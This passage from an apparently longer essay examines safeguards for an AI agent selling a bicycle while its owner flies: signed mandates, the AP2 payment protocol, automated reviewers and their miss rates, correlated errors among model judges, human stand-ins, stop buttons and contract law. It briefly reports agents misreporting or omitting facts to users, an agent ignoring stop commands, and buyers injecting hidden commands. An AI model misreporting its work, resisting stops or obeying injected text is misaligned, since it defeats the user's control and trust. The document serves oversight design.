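During Ana's flight, her agent can't check an offer with her, so someone or something else has to be able to refuse it. Her permission rules will stop a sale below $340, but they run inside her app, where the buyer can't see them and has to trust that her agent is allowed to sell. Other safeguards are a mandate that she signs before boarding, an automated reviewer, another person with authority, and checks by the buyer or the marketplace. They differ in how much information they use about what Ana wants and in whether whoever applies them has any reason to protect her.

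### What the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to build a mandate from the login systems that websites already use. When someone signs in to a shop with a Google account, Google acts as an identity provider, a company that confirms who the person is. The proposal extends this to agents through signed digital files called tokens. For Ana it would work like this:

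1. She logs in to her identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent has its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace or the buyer's agent, which verifies them with the provider and compares the agent's request with the limits.

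Any change to a signed token invalidates the signature, so an agent that has misread or lost its instructions can't give itself more authority. The signature proves only that Ana approved the text, and she may have misunderstood it.

The delegation token should also include an expiry time and an address where others can check whether Ana has revoked it. Expiry needs no action from anyone, but revocation works only if somebody reports it and the marketplace checks for it before completing a sale. A marketplace that checks the token only at six would still honour it at nine, even if Ana had revoked it at seven. She can't revoke it while she is flying, so the expiry time matters more to her, and she sets it to midnight, when she is due to land. If the plane is late, the agent loses its authority to sell and she may lose a buyer, but that is better than giving the agent authority with no end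 time.

The method may require Ana to authorise the agent separately at each service, and South and colleagues warn that the identity provider could track which services the agent uses.

### Purchases with the user absent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, its current specification, treats purchases differently depending on whether the user is there. A user who is present sees the finished basket and signs for it. A user who is leaving signs an "open" mandate, a set of conditions that a later purchase must meet. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100:

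1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The user signs two open mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other limits the payment. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. When the price drops, the shop signs a basket. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket with its own key.
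4. The shop checks the items against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount. They must reject the purchase if they find a condition they don't recognise.
5. If everything fits, the payment goes through, and the shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary software has to make these checks because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. It assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from manipulating a language model. An agent may still choose the worst shoes on the list, but it can't spend $300 on them. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

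Many companies have backed AP2, but there is little public evidence of how much people use it. VentureBeat reported that Google launched it with 60 other organisations. Google later released version 0.2, which added payments made while the user is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a related Mastercard design. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*. PayPal's description of how it could apply AP2 is a plan, not a report of use.

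AP2 covers what a user buys and pays, but Ana is selling. The buyer's agent could use AP2 to pay her. Her own agent would need a new type of mandate that sets a minimum sale price. The protocol's rules allow others to define such a mandate.

### Three offers during the flight

Suppose the marketplace supports such a mandate. Ana authorises one sale of the bicycle between 6 p.m. and midnight, for at least $340 in money. The buyer must pay in full through the marketplace before collecting it. Three offers arrive.

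| Offer | Comparison with the mandate | Result if the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $355, paid immediately | Meets every term | The marketplace completes the sale |
| $325, paid immediately | The price is too low | The marketplace rejects the acceptance |
| $350, paid immediately, from a former flatmate who owes Ana $200 | Meets every term | The marketplace completes the sale |

The mandate works as intended for the first two. It stops the $325 sale even if the buyer has persuaded Ana's agent that the price is fair. But she would never sell to the flatmate, and nothing in the mandate concerns him. She could have excluded him by name if she had thought of it. She could also have restricted the sale to buyers with at least ten good ratings, which might have kept him out along with many people she would have been happy to sell to.

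### Limits on the total

The words "one sale" are easy to forget. Without them, the agent could accept $350 from three buyers. Each sale would meet the terms, and Ana would owe three people a bicycle.

Spending also needs a limit on the total, not just on each action. If Ana lets a travel-booking agent spend up to $50 per action, 20 actions can cost her $1,000 without breaking the limit. Even without an attack, an agent that keeps retrying a booking that seems to have failed could do this in a few minutes. AP2 therefore has separate conditions for the size of each payment, the number and frequency of payments, and the total budget. With a total budget of $200, the fifth $50 payment fails.

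A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each action, because whoever checks it has to know about every earlier payment. If two payment companies each apply the $200 budget but count only the payments they handle, Ana can lose $400. The count also has to include payments still in progress, or two that arrive together might each seem to be within the budget. To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent to use the same mandate for overlapping purchases until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed.

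### Automated reviewers in coding tools

An automated reviewer considers each action in context, so it can respond to situations that a mandate doesn't cover. The best-documented ones work in coding tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that approves or blocks an agent's commands in place of the programmer. Reading files and editing the current project need no review. For riskier actions, a language model makes a quick first check that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with more reasoning and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user. If it can't ask, the software shuts it down.

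*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The reviewer considers only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted part of the computer in which the agent may work freely. In an illustration from internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have left the sandbox, and the reviewer blocked seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720.

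Both companies have published error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test from outside Anthropic that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and produced much less favourable results.

| Test | Bad actions that the reviewer missed | Acceptable actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
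| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of overreach and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| BestHub: 253 actions with ambiguous permissions | 81% | 20% |

These rates mostly reflect how hard the cases were. The 17% comes from the most realistic examples of overreach, but there were only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.9% depends on treating the users' approvals as correct, although people approve many things without reading them. The 81% is a second-hand figure and includes actions that auto mode lets through without review. The reviewer missed 70% of the riskier actions that should have gone to it.

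With only the quick first check, Anthropic's reviewer missed 6.6% of the real overreach and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check removed nearly all of the needless blocks but let more overreach through.

### Comparing reviewers with people

Even an imperfect automated reviewer may catch more dangerous commands than a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts, but auto mode did equally well throughout.

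The testers had little reason to care, since they were not working on their own code. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas much overreach is hard to recognise. Still, Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because another model graded the harm and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

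Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Ana can't do that during a flight, so without an automated reviewer she would have no review at all. But all of these figures come from coding, and an error rate for deleting files is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would recognise a bad bargain.

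### What a reviewer can judge

A reviewer can judge many of an agent's actions without knowing Ana's wishes. It can detect that the agent is about to delete a listing, send a bank statement to a stranger or promise the same bicycle to two people. It can also detect many lies and indirect leaks of private information that ordinary permission software would miss.

The reviewer does worse when the answer depends on what the user has agreed to. Anthropic examined real cases of overreach that its reviewer missed and found that in most of them the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, is not permission to overwrite its history. Ana's agent might treat "sell it tonight if you can" as permission to drop the condition about payment, and a reviewer could interpret it the same way. Writing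 "no exceptions" next to that condition would leave both less room for interpretation.

The former flatmate's offer is even harder to catch because it is polite, honest and above the minimum. A reviewer would have no reason to stop it without knowing about the $200 debt. Ana could let the reviewer read her old messages, which might mention the debt, but that would expose years of private correspondence to catch one unlikely buyer. The reviewer might also block people she has forgiven.

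Designers must also decide what the reviewer reads. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and outside text from influencing it directly. The reviewer did worse on the overreach cases when Anthropic included the omitted material. In a negotiation, however, the tool results include the buyer's messages, so a reviewer that doesn't read them can't detect that he has asked to pay in cash at the door. One solution is to have ordinary software extract the price, payment method and collection time from the offer form and pass only those to the reviewer.

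A reviewer also needs a rule for cases where it isn't sure. The reviewer in Yan's experiment sent them to the user. Ana is on a flight, so her reviewer has to decide these cases itself, and it should block anything that would commit her. Blocking an acceptable message does little harm because the agent can reword it. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, an agent that sends 100 acceptable messages has about a 33% chance of at least one needless block. But a needless block on an acceptance could lose the buyer, so the agent should keep his offer open and tell him that the sale needs a further check.

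### Why the reviewer may share the agent's mistakes

Suppose Ana's agent would make ten bad decisions in 100 sales, and a reviewer catches 90% of bad decisions on average. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one bad sale gets through. But if both misread her policy in the same way in five of those ten cases, at least five get through.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or model family.

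Using a reviewer from a different company seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and that accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Adding more reviewers therefore adds less protection than their number suggests.

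This problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as models begin to fail together. But these studies tested answers and ratings, and judging another agent's action is a different task from choosing one. It is not known how often a reviewer and an agent fail together in a negotiation.

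Changing the reviewer's job probably helps more than switching to another brand of model. Ordinary software can compare $325 with $340 and won't share a language model's misreading. A reviewer that sees Ana's original policy and the actual offer, but not the agent's summary, has to interpret them itself. A person may know something that neither model does.

### Another person with authority

Ana could let her brother, who would recognise the flatmate's name, refuse a sale on her behalf, as long as the app shows him each buyer before the agent accepts. Research on AI agents contains little about such stand-ins. South and colleagues mention only in passing that a system could ask "another authority" to confirm an action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, suggests approval by a person or a third party for sensitive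 actions in areas such as healthcare.

Ana's brother needs less power than she has. If he can only refuse a sale and stop the agent, the worst mistake he can make is to lose a buyer. If he can also lower the minimum price, a persistent buyer can pressure him too, and Ana may come home to find that he agreed to sell for $300 because it seemed reasonable to him. Her mandate should name him and list only the first two powers, so that the marketplace accepts his refusals but not any discount he offers.

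He also has to be reachable. The agent can choose how long to wait for him based on his usual reply time, as it would for Ana. It also needs a fallback action in case he can't be reached, for example because he is at the cinema.

A second person won't necessarily be careful, as Anthropic's testers showed. The brother will do better with two questions in an evening than with 40, and he needs the buyer's name, the price and the last few messages to answer them. Tomašev and colleagues warn against including people who have no real control over the outcome and are there only to take the blame. The brother would be in roughly that position if he had an "approve" button but no message history.

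Someone without a willing relative might pay the agent's provider for human review. The staff would be available all night, but they wouldn't know about the flatmate, they would read private messages, and their employer might earn more when sales go through.

### Checks by the buyer and the marketplace

The buyer has good reason to check that Ana's agent represents her, because otherwise he might pay for a bicycle he never receives, but he has no reason to check whether the price is too low for her. A user can therefore rely on the counterparty to verify a mandate's signature, but not to enforce limits that protect the user from that counterparty.

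Under AP2, a shop that isn't sure its product matches what an absent user asked for can send the purchase back for the user to confirm personally, which can help both sides. A buyer who isn't sure whether Ana's "large frame" will fit him could similarly ask her to confirm, though if he asked during her flight, the sale would be delayed until midnight.

Whoever enforces a price limit has to know it, but in a negotiation the other side could exploit that knowledge. AP2 reduces this problem by splitting the mandate, so that the shop receives the part about the items and the payment companies receive the part about the amount. But AP2 also allows shops to process their own payments, and a shop that does so might learn the most that the customer would pay. Ana's mandate should be split in the same way. The marketplace receives the $340 minimum, and the buyer's agent learns only that Ana's agent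 may sell this bicycle until midnight if the buyer pays in full first.

That makes the marketplace the most important outside check. It can reject a sale below the minimum, make sure the bicycle sells only once, and hold the money until the buyer has collected the bicycle. It could also delay an unusual sale, such as a $400 bicycle going for $40. Ana has to trust the marketplace to do all this correctly, and South and colleagues note that relying on another party to enforce restrictions makes that party a critical point of failure. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale may also be slow to add checks that prevent sales.

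### Agents that delegate to other agents

If a buyer wants delivery, Ana's agent might ask a courier company's agent for a quote. Her limits then have to apply to an agent that doesn't have her policy. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. The courier's agent needs the size of the bicycle and the two postcodes, but not Ana's minimum price. It shouldn't be able to accept an offer, and its permission should expire once it has given the quote.

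Some of this may be lost when one agent instructs another in ordinary sentences. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent should restate its limits in a structured form, such as "read-only access" to two named columns of a table, for the user or the first agent to approve. The restatement reveals a misunderstanding before the work begins, but while Ana is away, her agent has to notice it. AP2's specification does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

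An automated reviewer can also mistake an agent's instruction for a request from the user. In Claude Code, this can happen when an agent gives part of its work to a sub-agent and the reviewer watches only the sub-agent. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still see whether the user asked for it. It checks the sub-agent's actions again before the result comes back, in case something misled the sub-agent while it worked. The reviewer can block the handover, but if the second check finds a problem, it only adds a warning.

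In a longer chain of delegation, the user can't watch every agent directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent should check the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. If the courier's agent hires a driver's agent, Ana's agent receives the courier's report on the driver. Ana's agent then has to trust the courier's checking, and the paper proposes that an outside body certify it. The signature prevents the courier from denying the report later, but the report could still be false.

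If Ana's agent may spend $50 and gives each of four helpers permission to spend $50, the helpers can spend $200 of her money. They should share a single $50 budget instead.

### How many agents one person can oversee

A manager's "span of control" is the number of employees they can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and argue that designers need to find out how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They give no number, because it depends on the task, how reliable the agents are and how serious a mistake would be.

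A simple calculation shows why a user can reach the limit suddenly. Suppose each agent asks three questions an hour and Ana takes two minutes on average to answer each one, so one agent takes up 10% of her time. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from question to answer as 2/(1 − b) minutes, where b is the share of her time spent answering.

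| Agents | Share of Ana's time | Average time until she has answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.2 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from eight agents to nine doubles the wait, but her answers would probably get worse earlier than that. Eight agents would send her 24 questions an hour, so she would pass 50 in a little over two hours. After that many questions, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20.

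An automated reviewer raises the limit by handling most of the questions itself. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, it cut the number that reached a person by a factor of 240. By this formula, one person could then supervise far more agents, but she would know very little about what any of them was doing when a question eventually reached her. She would also rely on a single reviewer for all of them, so a mistake in its rules could affect every agent at once.

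### Alerts and remote stops

AP2's documentation recommends notifying users even when their agents act alone. An alert is useful if the recipient can still act on it. In the afternoon, Ana should hear that her agent has tried three times to do something the reviewer blocked, but not that it has answered a question about the pedals. During the flight, such an alert should go to her brother. When Ana lands, the app can show her one summary of everything, starting with whether the bicycle has sold and whether anyone is waiting for a reply.

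Her brother also needs a stop button that works from his phone. It should work without the agent's cooperation, unlike the commands that failed to stop Yue's OpenClaw agent. Pressing it should make the marketplace revoke the mandate, so that no later acceptance counts even if the agent keeps running. The revocation also has to reach any agents that Ana's agent has hired, because the courier's agent might otherwise still book a van.

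Some stops should be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions throughout the delegation chain when its behaviour looks suspicious or its reputation suddenly drops. This is quicker than waiting for a person, but a false alarm would interrupt honest negotiations. That risk is acceptable when the agent is negotiating over a bicycle. If it is halfway through rebooking a stranded family's flights, though, an abrupt stop could do more harm than the behaviour that triggered it.

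Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The brother, the reviewer and the marketplace can all be allowed to stop a sale, while only Ana can let the agent sell again.

### Stopping halfway through a negotiation

Switching off an agent doesn't cancel what it has already said. Suppose it offers the user's bicycle for $365 at 8:00 and promises to keep the offer open for an hour. The user's brother stops the agent at 8:20, and the buyer accepts at 8:30. If the stop only ended the program, the buyer thinks he has a deal but gets no reply. How to stop the agent safely therefore depends on how far the sale has gone.

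| Stage | What a safe stop does |
|---|---|
| The agent has only answered questions | Ends the conversation with a short message that the seller will reply later |
| The agent has made an offer without promising to hold it | Withdraws the offer and tells the buyer |
| The agent has promised to hold an offer | Makes no new offers, and keeps the promise until it runs out unless the offer itself was a mistake |
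| The two sides have agreed, but the buyer hasn't paid | Pauses payment and tells the buyer that a person will confirm the sale |
| The buyer has paid | Keeps the money with the marketplace and passes the collection to a person |

Ordinary software should carry out these steps from a record of open offers, because the agent's own behavior may have prompted the stop. The messages can use fixed wording such as "The seller has paused this sale and will reply by tomorrow morning", which doesn't mention the flight or suggest that anything is wrong with the bicycle.

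The third row is the hardest. If the brother stopped the agent because it was behaving strangely, he may not want to keep any of its promises. But, as with locks on a published floor, buyers will stop trusting promises that a seller can cancel at will. The marketplace could let him cancel if he gives a reason, which the buyer would see and Ana could check later.

Before shutting anything down, the app should also save the messages, the open offers, the mandate and the reason for the stop. When Ana turns on her phone at midnight, she may find that a buyer has paid $350 and her brother thinks the sale was a mistake. She will need that record to decide what to do.

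## Reviewing, undoing and answering for what the agent did

When Ana lands at midnight, she needs a short report of what the agent has committed her to and what she can still change. She also needs access to the full record, but she won't read six hours of messages while she waits for her luggage.

Suppose she had given each buyer a one-hour time limit. At 10:50 the first buyer's hour was nearly over, and his best offer was $340. The agent gave a second buyer ten minutes to make a better offer, as her policy required, and got no reply. At 11:00 it accepted the $340, and the first buyer paid through the marketplace. At midnight the second buyer offered $370. Her report might look like this.

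| | What happened | What Ana can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an answer | An offer of $370, which lapses at 12:30 | Tell the second buyer that the bicycle has sold |
| Commitments | Sold for $340 at 11:00, paid in full, collection on Saturday at 10 | Ask the buyer to change the time or to release her |
| Limits approached | The sale was exactly at her floor. At 8:40 the marketplace rejected the agent's attempt to accept $325 | Find out why the agent tried, before she uses it again |
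| Information disclosed | The repair receipt to three buyers, her address to the first buyer after he paid, and "she can't reply before midnight" to two buyers | Nothing will take these back |
| Offers refused | $310 and $335 | Write to the $335 buyer if the sale falls through |

The $370 offer comes first because it has the nearest deadline. The rejected $325 sale did no harm tonight, but it means that the agent misread her policy or that a buyer talked it into the sale. A report listing only completed actions would leave this attempt out. The refused offers help her judge her instructions. If the agent had turned down six offers of $335 and sold nothing, her floor was probably too high.

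### Records and explanations

Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport to their own users, so the facts in this report should come from records that the agent can't edit. The marketplace records which offers the agent accepted and which messages it sent. The payment company has the receipts, and the permission software logs blocked requests.

An agent can also leave things out of its report without saying anything false. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of students using OpenClaw, one participant complained that the agent had created an extra file and "failed to mention" it. A log of file changes would have listed the file.

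Records also have gaps. The message log contains "she can't reply before midnight", but ordinary software won't recognise that as a hint about Ana's flight. A separate model could search the log for possible disclosures, as long as each item links to the message so that Ana can check it. The records also show that the agent refused $335, but not why. The agent can give a reason, but the report should label it as the agent's explanation, because nothing confirms it.

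A more useful record puts the relevant rule next to each action, such as "accept $340 or more during the flight, set by you at 5:12 p.m." Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that users must be able to identify what an agent did, under which authority and for what purpose. With the rule in view, Ana can tell whether the agent broke her instructions or followed instructions she now regrets.

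Many organisations may not keep records this good. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes an exercise in which executives worked through a crisis at an invented company whose records were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done. She also cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light.

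### What the user can undo

Ana can reverse some actions herself, for example by restoring a deleted listing or withdrawing an offer that nobody has accepted. For other actions, she can only repair the damage at a cost. Vogel retells a Forbes report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

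Ana can't reverse a disclosure, and money doesn't repair it. If the agent gives her address to a stranger, she can ask the marketplace to block him, but he still knows where she lives. She also can't take back her minimum price once the agent has revealed it, although that stops mattering once the bicycle has sold.

How easily she can undo something also depends on when she finds out. At 11:01, cancelling the $340 sale would barely inconvenience the buyer. By Saturday morning he may have turned down another bicycle and borrowed a van, so she would owe him more than a refund. Once he has ridden it home, she would have to persuade him to sell it back. The report should give a deadline for undoing each action, and an interface can safely leave an action to later review only if the user will see the report before that deadline. A disclosure can't be undone, so permission rules have to protect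 her beforehand, like the one that withholds her address until the buyer has paid.

### Regret without an error

People can be unhappy with an agent that has done its job well. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where the user regrets letting the agent act at all rather than regretting an error it made. They invited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to use OpenClaw for five tasks in sessions of about 45 minutes. The files were realistic but invented, and the emails went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 and wrote down what seemed most confusing or risky.

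| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, though most considered the email itself adequate or good. They wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, though the schedule was useful.

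Pochampally and colleagues describe the email as unauthorised, but the task told students to have the agent write and send it. One student admitted asking for this but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail" to stop the agent from sending the message before a person had reviewed it. The students had authorised the agent to send an email, then found that they also wanted to approve the one it wrote.

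Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email stood out because it was irreversible and reached another person. They had expected the assignment check to carry the highest stakes, but students were comfortable with it. The agent only checked the files and never submitted them, so the email was the only task in which it did something irreversible. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the discomfort. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and 20 computer science students are a small and unusual sample. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell which feature of the email mattered most.

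Ana could feel the same about the $340 sale. She allowed it and the agent followed her rules, but she may still wish it had shown her the buyer and the price first. Fifteen of the students asked for better previews, but a preview doesn't help someone who is on a plane. A user who can't preview a deal might instead want a chance to cancel it afterwards.

### The veto window

A veto window is a period after a deal in which the user may cancel it. Suppose the marketplace lets Ana cancel until 1 a.m. without giving a reason. At midnight she sees the $370 offer, cancels the $340 sale and earns $30 more. The first buyer gets his money back, but for an hour he believed he had bought the bicycle. If he would have paid up to $360, he also loses a bargain worth $20 to him.

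The window gives Ana a free option, since she keeps the $340 unless a better offer arrives and she takes that instead. With a 30% chance of a $370 offer before 1 a.m., the option is worth $9 to her (30% of the extra $30). It costs the first buyer $6 on average (30% of $20), and he receives nothing in return.

A buyer who knows about the window will offer less. Suppose he could buy another bicycle tonight, with no window, that would also leave him $20 better off. With a 70% chance of getting Ana's bicycle, he would find it equally attractive at a price P where 0.7 × (360 − P) = 20. That price is about $331, which is below Ana's floor of $340, so there would be no sale. The buyer may want a window too, in case he finds a cheaper bicycle, and then neither side can rely on the deal.

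Cancelling can still be worthwhile overall, because the second buyer values the bicycle more than the first does. A cancellation fee lets all three people benefit. If Ana must pay the first buyer $20 to cancel, he is about as well off as if he had got the bicycle, and she still gains $10. If the second offer were only $355, the fee would exceed her gain, so she would keep the original deal. The marketplace doesn't know that the first buyer would have paid $360, so it would have to set a standard fee, such as 5% of the price.

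Another solution is to allow cancellation only when the agent has done something its user couldn't have expected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer several versions of such a term in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The text is a working draft for contracts between businesses, and the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms, has not adopted it. In one version, a business can either keep the deal or disown the unexpected action by promptly notifying the other side. That choice is again a free option, though a much narrower one. In another, the business must object promptly, and the two sides then review the action and may agree to set it aside.

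Under any of these versions, Ana would probably have to honour the $340 sale, because she had allowed that price. A sale at $325 would count as unexpected if the contract defines "unexpected" by the limits the user set. The buyer can't see those limits, so he might suspect her of inventing one after a better offer arrived, but her signed mandate, dated before the flight, would show that she had set it earlier.

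A ten-minute window would be useless to Ana during the flight unless her brother could act for her, and a six-hour window would be hard on the buyer. The agent could instead tell him, "I can agree to $340 if the seller confirms by 12:30." He then knows that the deal isn't firm and can keep looking. Because he can back out too, Ana may lose the sale. The app should tell the buyer which arrangement applies before he pays.

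### When an agent's deal binds its user

Without a veto window, Ana can get out of the $340 sale only if the buyer or the law releases her. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. The slides *Delegating to Machines* point out that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Ana therefore can't get out of the sale by explaining that she was on a plane.

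The Act covers sales between private people as well as businesses, provided both sides have agreed to deal electronically. Using an online marketplace would normally be good evidence of that agreement. The Act leaves most questions about the content of the contract to other law.

One of its rules lets people undo mistakes, but it mainly protects those dealing with someone else's agent. The Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Suppose a human buyer types $390 when he means $350, and Ana's agent accepts at once. He can cancel if the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, but he has to tell Ana promptly, return anything he has received and not have benefited from it. Her app can avoid the problem with a screen that asks him to confirm the price.

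The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the rule more broadly, as a way for individuals to avoid transactions made by agents. The rule's wording does little to support that reading when Ana's own agent makes the mistake. The Act's drafters left a machine's errors mainly to the ordinary law of mistake, which may release her if the buyer had reason to know that something was wrong.

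Lawyers also disagree about how to treat an agent that exceeds its instructions. The British law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, argues that software has no legal identity and so can't legally be an agent. Cripps treats it as an instrument whose user is bound by the terms it accepts. *Delegating to Machines* instead applies apparent authority, from the law on human agents. A shop may be able to hold a user to a deal if it reasonably believed that the agent had permission, for example because the agent used the user's own account. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks when a user's delegation and the agent's conduct together amount to consent, and whether the agent stayed within the limits its user set.

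For a sale at $325, all this probably leads to the same result, which is that the buyer can keep the bicycle. He dealt with Ana's account, and the part of her mandate that he could read didn't include her minimum price, so he had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. Hiding the minimum protects her bargaining position but weakens her case if the agent ignores it and the marketplace fails to block the sale.

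### International proposals and a 2026 ruling

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. The text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) are based on the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

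Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception. The other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Here is how the article would probably work for Ana's bicycle, which she listed at $400.

| Sale | Could Ana reasonably have expected it? | Should the buyer have known she didn't? | Can he rely on it? |
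|---|---|---|---|
| $340, within her rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| $325, below her private floor | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| $40, after the agent drops a digit | No | Yes | No |
| $325, after the buyer hides commands to the agent in a message | No | Yes | No |

The last column is harder to fill in when the buyer also uses an agent, because it isn't clear what a buyer "knew" if only his software read the messages. The Commission considered adding a rule about this but left the question to judges.

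The European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants, which its members adopted in April 2025, are also proposals and would give consumers more protection. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's actions, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At the same webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably.

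The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers only contracts between consumers and businesses. Ana's sale to another private person would apparently fall outside the rules, but a traveller whose agent accepts an airline's voucher could benefit from them.

On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court decided the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The ruling covers only anti-hacking laws and depends on the facts of the case, so it doesn't determine who has to honour a purchase or pay for an agent's mistake. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s browser analogy leaves a liability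 vacuum* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the ruling that the user is responsible for the agent's actions. Retailers can still sue over breaches of their terms of service, as Ballard Spahr (2026) tells its clients, so a user whose agent enters a site that bans agents may face legal trouble.

### Who should pay

Suppose the marketplace's check fails and the agent sells the bicycle for $325. Ana considered $340 the least she should accept tonight, so she has lost $15. The buyer, who would have paid $360, has gained $35.

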